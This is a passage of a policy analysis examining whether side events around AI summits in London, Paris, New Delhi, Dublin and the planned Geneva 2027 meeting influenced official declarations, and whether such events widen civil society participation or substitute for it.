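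However, the issues were under discussion long before the Fringe. According to Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024), a law firm's summary, the original white paper already included fairness among its five principles for AI. More than 545 individuals and organisations then took part in the consultation, and any of them could have raised discrimination or training. A match between the Fringe and the response would not be strong evidence that the Fringe influenced it, because bias and skills were so widely discussed that the response would probably have treated them the same way without the Fringe.

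Regulators were already planning the AI and Digital Hub, an advice service, when they discussed it on their panel at the Fringe in the British Library. The Hub then appeared in the official response, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), but the idea did not originate at the Fringe. A match between a side event and a later government document can therefore be misleading as evidence of influence.

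The response also included £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, similar to what both civil society and industry wanted. The government had announced the money before the Fringe's paper was public. Officials might have heard the request at the British Library, or just as easily from the regulators themselves.

The government did not agree to the most demanding request from the Fringe's civil society contributors, which was for binding rules. It preferred to understand the risks better before legislating. Members of the People's Panel had also wanted binding rules, and one asked how anyone could regulate without "repercussions". The government made a case for future legal requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems, but it set no date for them.

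In the introduction to the response, the government credits the consultation submissions, the achievements of the Bletchley summit and "themes from our engagement ahead of the Summit", which gives some indication of what officials had used. The last phrase refers to the government's own programme of events. Stronger evidence of the Fringe's influence would be an internal note citing one of its sessions, or a policy that officials changed after attending one.

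### Britain's own workshops

The British government collected outside views through events that officials organised with chosen partners. It named six partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. Four of the six were also partners in the Fringe. These four had already been able to give officials their opinions in October, so any influence they had cannot be attributed to the Fringe.

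According to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the Academy's round table on 12 October was one of four official events meant to inform the planning of the summit. Officials met privately with experts from the social sciences, humanities and arts. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), published by the Academy, records the themes they discussed. It gave outsiders at least a partial view of the advice, but did not show who had said what.

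Two official documents, the Chair's Summary of the summit and the white paper response, give these workshops some credit. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government included the conversations hosted by the four institutions among the things that had allowed "substantive, practical discussion", but it did not mention the Fringe. Both documents credit the workshops in general terms, and neither identifies a decision that changed because of one.

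The international report on the state of AI science is still the best candidate for such a decision, as workshop participants had more or less asked for it. But Matt Clifford told MPs a week later that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had inspired it. Officials may have got the idea from there and found that workshop participants agreed with it.

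Clifford was giving evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, five days after he had spoken at the Fringe. The transcript is *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). An MP asked about the government's work with outside organisations, and Emran Mian, a senior official at the department behind the summit, gave the same four institutions as examples. When she said that some groups had felt left out, Mian replied that some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone" and pointed to the published list of civil society organisations that had attended.

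Clifford's evidence also shows that a subject prominent at the Fringe could reach the summit through the government's own researchers. Researchers from its new AI Safety Institute opened each of the summit's round tables with a presentation. One presentation, on bias, showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class. Campaigners who had complained about the summit's narrow focus would probably have welcomed it.

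### Did the government answer the People's Panel?

The government is not known to have responded to the People's Panel's seven recommendations. Officials had a chance to hear about the project, since Katie Arthur of the science ministry gave evidence as an expert witness the day before the members agreed on their recommendations. It is unclear whether anyone in her department later considered them.

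The people who replied on the day came mostly from companies, charities and research bodies. At the end of the session, Davies asked the audience which recommendations they could commit to championing. One audience member singled out the proposal on retraining workers as "specific and tangible", but such praise did not oblige anyone to act.

Two weeks later, Davies asked readers where others were using the Panel's work. He could name one example, a reference in the environmental charity Global Action Plan's account of an event on AI and climate change. The following March, the organisers held an online discussion of what they had learned. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously among the next challenges.

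Before the Panel met in London, the government answered a House of Lords question about what role citizens' assemblies might play in decisions about AI. The answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), was dated 26 October, the day after the Panel's first online meeting. Camrose, the minister, mentioned the four official workshops, public question-and-answer sessions on social media, and surveys and focus groups, but did not say whether citizens' assemblies would have a role. The government evidently wanted to know what the public thought, but it did not commit to letting a group like the Panel advise it regularly.

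Panel members found more interest elsewhere. In January 2024 one member, Janet, spoke at a school conference on AI in Truro, and several joined a workshop on technology in schools. Another, Margaret, was due to speak at the Turing Institute's national conference in March. These appearances may have influenced teachers and researchers, but they had little to do with the official summits.

### What happened to the Paris papers?

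The French organisers never promised that side events would influence the summit. The preamble to the Paris AI Action Summit's charter gave the purpose of side events as broadening "the scope and the number of discussions" that week. Recognition required a summary paper, but the charter did not connect that paper to the declaration. Governments already had the declaration's text when the events took place, so the timing ruled out such a connection anyway.

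It is unclear how many hosts submitted a paper, who read the papers or whether the organisers published any. If around 70 events each produced one, the French government should have a useful record of what participants discussed. A list of the papers, with a short note on any that officials used in later work, would show whether the side events fed into official work. Researchers could also ask the hosts for copies.

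Some hosts published their own accounts. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced that it had brought experts together to discuss AI and cybersecurity and had published a report on the subject. The report proposes a way to decide whether threats from AI require new international rules or governments can adapt existing ones. The announcement is dated 11 February, so the Forum had probably written most of the report before the discussion.

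The 50 public-interest projects that the Forum selected offer firmer evidence of official recognition. Four of them also received the French government's "AI Convergence" label from the General Secretariat for Investment, an agency that reports to the prime minister. This links an outside organisation's selection to a government scheme, but it does not show that a side event influenced anyone, because the 50 projects came from a call for proposals and had a place inside the Grand Palais. Their teams may also have applied for the label separately.

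Renaissance Numérique promised to send the "wish list" from its civil society morning to the organisers of the next summit. It is unclear whether the Indian government received the list or what it did with it.

### What happened to the Indian reports?

India promised the hosts of pre-summit events more influence over the summit than France had. In its call for proposals, IndiaAI wanted these events to produce recommendations that would "directly inform and enrich the Summit's deliberations". Hosts could also ask to hold a follow-up event during the summit, which would give them a second chance to present their conclusions.

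IndiaAI could choose to publish the reports but accepted no obligation to act on them. The call did not specify who would read them or how they would reach the people drafting the declaration.

Most hosts at least had time to get their proposals to officials. If the Observer Research Foundation's round table in Cairo was an affiliated event, its report was due three months before the revised declaration circulated in Brussels, so officials could have considered the proposed funds for AI infrastructure and multilingual AI. The date of the first draft is unknown, so hosts may have had less time to influence the text.

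The number of reports was a bigger problem. If 500 hosts had each sent only four pages, officials would have had 2,000 pages to sort by subject and summarise before they could use them. There is no known official synthesis of the reports, although the ministry may have made one for internal use.

#### The seven working groups

The reports were most likely to have an effect through the summit's seven working groups. Each group covered one of the summit's themes and brought together governments, international organisations and experts. According to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, the groups were to identify challenges, share good practice and propose action. The Chennai meeting was on 10 January 2026, and the group on economic growth met in Lucknow two days later.

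That group's web page had a section for related pre-summit events and a form where the public could submit ideas of up to 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth* told visitors that their contributions would help to "shape the future of global AI". The page shows that IndiaAI saw some connection between the events and the groups, but not that the groups received the hosts' reports.

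Organiser, a weekly that supports the Indian government, reported in *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) that the working groups and five "Expert Engagement Groups" produced a substantial body of policy and technical work, with contributions from more than 100 countries. The article is meant to present the summit as a success, and it does not break the contributions down by source. Tracing a proposal from Cairo or Johannesburg would require the groups' successive drafts and reference lists.

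The final declaration follows the same seven themes as the groups, according to News On AIR (2026). All seven were already in the call for proposals, and hosts had to fit their events to one of them to get official affiliation. An event on AI skills would therefore resemble the declaration's section on human capital even if no official had read the event's report, so the shared themes don't show that the pre-summit events influenced the declaration.

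The ministry said its own consultations had shaped the themes. According to AI Spectrum India, it described the pre-summit events more loosely, as a way to "bring in diverse perspectives and build momentum". Building momentum is a different aim from changing a text.

The one clear case of borrowed wording is in the rules for side events. Both the French charter and the Indian call require hosts to encourage "active engagement and collaboration within the AI community", and their sentences on accessibility are also identical. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so its officials very probably worked from the French document. A similar match between an event's report and the summit declaration would be good evidence that the declaration drew on the event, but none has been found.

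#### What the government did publish

IndiaAI did publish the views of more than 100 company leaders in *The Impact Agenda*, which describes itself as a product of discussions before and during the summit. The government had also planned six collections of AI projects, on health, energy, gender, agriculture, education and disability. These were examples of AI in use, whereas the hosts' reports were supposed to contain recommendations.

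The company leaders' collection shows that the government could gather and publish the opinions of a large group. There is no known equivalent for trade unions, campaign groups or the hosts of pre-summit events, though a small organisation that had paid for its own workshop and submitted its report on time might reasonably have expected one.

#### What the hosts claimed

Several hosts described their events as contributions to official work. The Observer Research Foundation made the strongest claim. Yadav and colleagues wrote that the conclusions of its 22 events would inform the summit's discussions and "contribute towards the Leaders' Declaration". This was a prediction, written before the summit ended. Their compilation came out in February 2026, when the declaration was almost or completely finished, although officials could have seen reports on individual events earlier.

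Carnegie India was more cautious about its December dialogue with the foreign ministry. It hoped that some of the ideas "could translate into outcomes for the working groups" and inform their "zero drafts", the first versions of a text that negotiators discuss. The event was well placed to do this because it took place about a month before the January meetings, and the ministry, as co-host, would have had an interest in the results. If the drafts became public, researchers could compare them with the dialogue's report.

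In its report on the project, the Global Network Initiative describes contact with the Indian government from March 2025 to February 2026, a longer relationship than a single event could provide. Its partner, the Centre for Communication Governance, already had connections in the government. If the partners influenced the government, regular meetings over those 11 months may have mattered more than the reports they filed.

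Reports on sessions held during the summit came too late for the declaration and could only have informed later work, such as the Geneva summit.

### What indirect effects did the events have?

#### Officials in the room

Officials could learn from an event without citing it. Peter Kyle spoke at the 2023 Fringe as an opposition politician and was in charge of AI policy by the time of the Paris summit. Abhishek Singh, the head of IndiaAI, spoke at an Indian think tank's side event in Paris a year before his organisation ran the New Delhi programme. Both men would have discussed AI with many other people in the meantime, so it is impossible to say what they learned from these events.

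Ministers also had their own reasons to attend. Donelan used her speech at the Fringe to explain decisions the government had already made, including the creation of the AI Safety Institute. She spoke at the start of the week, before most of the discussions took place.

#### A wider agenda

The official agenda gradually moved closer to that of the first Fringe. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Nidhi Singh, 2026), Carnegie India's review of the New Delhi summit, describes how the summits shifted their focus from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's practical effects. The speakers at the British Library had spent much of the Fringe week on those effects.

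The Fringe may have helped make this wider agenda seem normal, but the host governments' choices are a simpler explanation. France wanted to attract investment and promote its AI companies. India wanted poorer countries to have better access to the technology. Both would probably have broadened the agenda without any events in London. Participants at Bletchley had already discussed current harms such as discrimination and election interference, so the subject was not new to governments.

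#### Coalitions and later appointments

Some projects continued after the summit where they began. AI Safety Connect held meetings in Paris, New York and New Delhi, and PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI, met in Paris and New Delhi. Whatever their effect on governments, these series have given researchers and campaigners regular contact with one another.

The Paris Peace Forum and everyone.AI wanted their coalition on children and AI to support research, promote understanding of AI and write guidelines. It is unclear whether later summit documents mention the coalition. The coalition on sustainable AI was an official initiative from the beginning, since it came out of a forum run by the French government.

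In Britain, some critics of the Bletchley summit later joined a panel that advises the government on its own use of AI. Jeni Tennison, whose organisation ran the People's Panel and helped to coordinate the open letter, chairs it. Another member is Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC, who wrote in 2023 that big technology companies dominated the summit. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, a minister told the members about the government's ambitions, and they discussed how to provide effective advice and "constructive challenge".

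Their campaign in 2023 may have made them better known to officials. But Tennison had previously run the Open Data Institute and had long experience of data policy, so she would have been an obvious candidate anyway, and the appointment came under a different government. It gives two of the critics more regular access to officials than anyone got from the week-long Fringe at the British Library, but that doesn't show that the Fringe led to the appointment.

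### The four answers for each summit

The table includes Britain's official workshops for comparison. "In time" means that the channel was open before governments had settled the declaration.

| Events | Input channel | In time? | Inputs published? | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fringe, London, 2023 | None, though officials attended | Probably not | Yes, by the organisers in February 2024 | None shown |
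| British government's workshops, 2023 | Yes, into summit planning | Yes | In summary | General credit in two official documents |
| AI Fringe after the Seoul summit, 2024 | None known | No, held two weeks later | Recordings only | None known |
| Recognised side events, Paris, 2025 | Summary paper from each host | No | Unclear, apart from some hosts' own accounts | None known |
| Pre-summit events, 2025–26 | Report to IndiaAI within seven days | Yes for most | By some hosts, with no known official collection | None known |
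| Main-summit sessions, New Delhi, 2026 | Report to IndiaAI afterwards | No | Unclear | None known |

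## Do side events widen participation or stand in for it?

Side events have let many more people discuss AI around the summits than the official meetings could seat. Few of those people are known to have influenced what governments decided, and critics argue that hosts use the events to make a closed summit look open. Supporters of side events mostly see participation as joining the debate, while critics see it as sharing in decisions, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

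### The argument that they widen participation

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments reach agreement more easily in a small group.
2. A small summit leaves out most of the people who study AI's effects or live with them.
3. Side events give those people somewhere to meet, and the contacts they make outlast the week.
4. Officials and journalists are in town, so neglected subjects have a chance of reaching them.

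Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, make a detailed case for a small core group. Writing before the Paris summit, they credited the format of the early meetings with results such as the Bletchley Declaration and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. They proposed one track in which countries with advanced AI and the leading AI companies would discuss how to govern the most capable systems, and another in which a broader group would discuss AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host. They warned that adding subjects such as misinformation to the core agenda could entangle it in wider disputes over social media.

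The case for keeping the negotiations small and holding the wider debate alongside them also supports side events, though it is not strictly a defence of them, because the proposed broader track would be official.

The difficulty is deciding who gets the few seats. Velasco and colleagues would include AI companies because they build the systems, but in their summary of recommendations they do not give trade unions or campaign groups a comparable place. Two of the 30 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, although, according to the paper, not every author agreed with every recommendation.

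New Delhi is also evidence against blaming civil society's exclusion on a shortage of seats. The organisers had room for huge crowds and still kept civil society out on the day of the Prime Minister's speech, as the Global Network Initiative pointed out.

There is better evidence that side events build networks. Alanoca and Okolo observed that outside events had "quietly become more formalized spaces" for people working on AI ethics and safety, especially those sidelined by the official agenda. Their examples were PAIRS, AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and the Global Network Initiative's own meeting in New Delhi. The Global Network Initiative brought academics and campaigners to the city, many of whom might not have come otherwise.

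It is harder to show that neglected subjects reached officials who were not already interested in them. IT for Change's closed dialogue with the Australian government did raise people's control over their data with officials. But the government helped to organise the meeting, so it probably already thought the subject mattered.

The Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner describe a "participation paradox" in which summits increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda. Their criticism is more persuasive because they organise side events themselves.

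### The argument that they stand in for it

Critics reach their conclusion by a different route:

1. Hosts point to side events and open sessions as evidence that a summit is inclusive.
2. Governments and companies make the decisions in closed meetings, which the events do not affect.
3. Holding an event costs money, so companies, states and large institutions hold more of them.
4. Where organisers have to promote the summit in return for its logo, critics stay away or soften what they say.

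The host therefore gets credit for participation without giving up any control.

Sinha similarly argued that the language of "democratic AI" let India present its New Delhi summit as different, even though industry had largely driven the agenda. He thought both France and India had treated their summits as trade events, aimed above all at attracting private investment. India expected more than $200 billion in investment over the following two years. If investment was the aim, a long list of panels provided good publicity without interfering with it.

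Alanoca and Okolo wrote more bluntly that "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality." AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* adds that summits have consistently reserved their second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. A host can withdraw access that it grants, and the Global Network Initiative objected that India had "granted" the terms of inclusion rather than negotiated them.

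The claim about decisions is the best supported of the four, because nobody has traced the wording of a summit declaration to a side event. The claim about money is also broadly right, although small groups have managed by borrowing rooms or sharing an event. The claim about softened criticism is weaker, because France's requirement that recognised events promote the summit did not keep all critics out of them.

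Even if all four claims are true, they do not quite show that side events *stand in* for participation. That would require that, without side events, the host would have opened the official meetings or at least faced more pressure to open them. The Bletchley summit is evidence against this, because Britain had no scheme for recognising outside events and still kept its summit closed. When people complained, the government pointed mainly to its own preparatory meetings.

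Side events could still weaken a complaint, since a minister can point to them in reply. No one seems to have measured how often this happens or whether it works.

### Is a seat inside worth more?

Many campaigners would give up a side event for a place in the main meeting. Bletchley offers a partial test, because some civil society participants in the main meeting there published a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. Its 12 signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

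The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws and to pass new ones on independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They preferred enforceable rules to voluntary measures. They wrote that any new AI institute should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and that research meant to guide policy should have "unambiguous independence from industry influence". They described themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities AI affects, and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

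These requests closely resemble what civil society groups were asking for at the British Library that week, unsurprisingly, since three of the 12 (the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Responsible AI UK) were also partners in the AI Fringe. The signatories were inside the summit but did not get binding rules. In Seoul six months later, companies made voluntary commitments, the approach the signatories had argued against.

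The statement is a limited test because most of the academic and civil society participants did not sign it. Some may have been satisfied with the summit, and others may have lacked the authority to sign for their employers. Participants may also have changed an official's mind in a closed session without leaving a record.

Attending a meeting also allows people to challenge what is said there. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI defended AI's energy use by remarking that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Alanoca and Okolo considered the comparison misleading and argued that such claims go unchallenged when civil society is not actively engaged. Someone at the same meeting could have answered him immediately, while a speaker at a side event could give the same answer but to a different audience.

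Companies appear to have got more from their seats than charities did. Companies could offer governments something in return, such as a commitment to publish how they manage risks. Charities could offer evidence and public support, which ministers could more easily ignore.

A seat inside the summit is therefore probably worth more than a side event if its holder can help set the agenda or has something to bargain with. Otherwise, the difference may be small. The Global Network Initiative reached a similar view and asked for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together. The Paris summit tried something like this through its steering committee and contact groups, with mixed results.

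### Does independence mean much if companies pay?

If an event is independent of government, officials cannot cancel it, move it to a smaller room or withdraw its logo. That protection is worth having even when a company funds the event, particularly if the speakers want to criticise the host government.

A side event can be independent of government and still be constrained by its sponsor. Speakers at an event paid for by AI companies may feel free to attack a minister's plans but much less comfortable discussing whether those companies have too much power. Speakers at a university event with government approval could have the opposite problem. Asking what a particular funder would prefer people not to discuss is more useful than labelling an event independent or not.

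If organisers applied the Bletchley signatories' standard for research to side events, they would have to turn down a lot of money. The Global Network Initiative accepted company sponsorship for its meeting in New Delhi. A month later, its managing director and three colleagues wrote that AI summits often resembled "trade shows showcasing industrial prowess". The sponsorship evidently did not prevent that criticism, though it may have affected other, less visible choices.

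Philanthropic funders also have their own aims. The Future of Life Institute, which supported AI Safety Connect, would naturally prefer meetings about extreme risks. Organisers could deal with much of this by publishing who paid, how much, and who chose the speakers, but very few have done so.

### Dublin: a closed summit with a counter-event

Ireland held an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 as part of its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws. The summit was not part of the series that began at Bletchley. The organiser, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026), expected 1,500 delegates, including chief executives, investors, public sector leaders and journalists.

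Entry to Ireland's AI summit was by invitation, and the guest list was not public. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted the speaking slots on the agenda the week before the event. Companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 slots (82%), ministers and European commissioners had seven, and a trade unionist had one. A panel on AI in health had speakers from four companies but nobody representing patients or health authorities. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had promised academics in its official notice, *International AI Summit*, but Carolan found none among the speakers.

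Access to this meeting was valuable because Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules that critics describe as deregulation. It is not known whether anyone discussed the package privately at the summit.

The trade unionist was a late addition. Irish unions had complained publicly in July, and the organisers later gave the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) a ten-minute slot shared with an employers' group. The Financial Services Union (FSU) also secured a delegate's place after lobbying the government and meeting the minister responsible for AI. Its general secretary, John O'Connell, said in the union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026) that "Unions should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite".

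The CWU's branch for technology workers held its own two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit on 10 and 11 October. DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) invited workers, researchers and artists to propose sessions and described the event as "not a blanket rejection of technology". The speakers included Abeba Birhane, who had briefed the People's Panel in London three years earlier. The branch met at the union's headquarters, so it needed no sponsor to provide a room. Rubin (2026), *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI*, covered the meeting for the American broadcaster NPR.

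The Centre for Digital Ethics planned a gentler event than the workers' meeting and called it a "complementary public-interest conversation". In the terms used for Bletchley, the Centre's was a fringe event and the workers' meeting was a counter-event.

The Dublin counter-event fits fairly well with the argument that side events widen participation. It gave workers two days to discuss a subject that had ten minutes on the official programme, and it got some international press coverage. There is no sign that it changed anything at the summit, where the unions won their small roles by complaining and lobbying.

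The Dublin counter-summit gives less support to the view that side events stand in for participation, because the Irish government could hardly cite a hostile event as proof of its own openness. If anything at Dublin made the government look open, it was the single union speaker on the official stage, since a token seat inside can make a host look inclusive just as a side event can.

### What has Switzerland announced for Geneva?

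Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) is about the Geneva summit's dates, but the minister, Albert Rösti, was calling for such processes in AI governance generally, not describing the summit. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he was speaking at a United Nations meeting in July on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments chaired by Switzerland. The coalition also wanted the UN to set an example.

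Swiss officials did tell ThePrint that the summit would be an inclusive platform. They have announced a programme of earlier events, and several organisations have made plans for the summit itself:

- "Road to Geneva" is a series of pre-events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Hosts can announce events on the summit website, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
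- digitalswitzerland, an official partner of the summit, plans a large side event with the working title "Swiss/Global Hub for Trustworthy AI", where organisations can show their innovations.
- Swissnex, a Swiss network that promotes research and innovation abroad, is recruiting people for a programme that will help to shape an official side event.
- The third PAIRS symposium and the UN telecoms agency's AI for Good summit will take place alongside the Geneva meeting, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

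It is unclear how the Swiss organisers decide which events to approve, or whether approved hosts must promote the summit or submit a report.

#### Influence or a logo?

C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* advertises a conference on 10 November 2026, run by a centre at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The page announces official approval and gives two summit hashtags as signs of affiliation, but it mentions no route from the conference to the summit's planners. The organisers promised to publish the results.

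Despite its affiliation, the programme included criticism of cuts to research and education, and the question of whether Switzerland had a strategy for AI sovereignty "or merely an implementation plan". Civil society was less visible. In the session on industry and civil society, both speakers named in advance came from companies, and a talk on who gets left behind still had no speaker.

Side events widen participation more when a government asks for advice than when it only lends a logo. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, reported that the Swiss government had asked it to host a launch workshop in Zurich for 40 people. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate the discussion, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The organisers also collected 55 written submissions through an open form, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shape Switzerland's AI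 Summit Strategy*, where they promised that the submissions would "feed into the strategic thinking of the Swiss Government".

This input channel opened more than a year before the summit, and the organisers published a summary of what they heard. That is better than anything known to have happened with the Paris papers or the Indian reports. But the summary does not attribute comments, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal came from a bank or a charity.

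digitalswitzerland makes a bolder claim for its status. It says that as an official partner it can "contribute directly to shaping it", where "it" could mean either the summit or the wider debate on Switzerland's AI future. Nothing public shows what the partnership allows it to change.

#### The agenda

In May 2026 the Swiss communications office joined the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner for an online workshop with more than 65 participants. The Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) records that participants asked for a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda, an explanation of how its input affected decisions, and money for side events. Swiss officials said the format and scope were still open.

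Three months later, the government settled on the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two broad priorities. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the work. Civil society has no known formal role in choosing the detailed agenda. Almost anything said in Zurich or at the May workshop would fit such a general theme, so it is little evidence of whether officials listened.

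#### The money

The main event of the 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti expected the summit to succeed despite this "rather small" budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026, in German). The government has promised that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise does not mention side events, where a sponsor could still choose the subject and the speakers.

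Participants at the May workshop most consistently asked for help with travel and visas. Alanoca and Okolo made the same request because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities. Swissnex offers most of its participants 2,000 francs for a week in San Francisco, with extra support available for NGOs. Giving the same amount to 50 people from poorer countries would cost 100,000 francs, less than 2% of the main event's budget. But 2,000 francs might not cover a long flight and several nights in Geneva, and some people would still not get a visa. No such fund for the summit is known so far.
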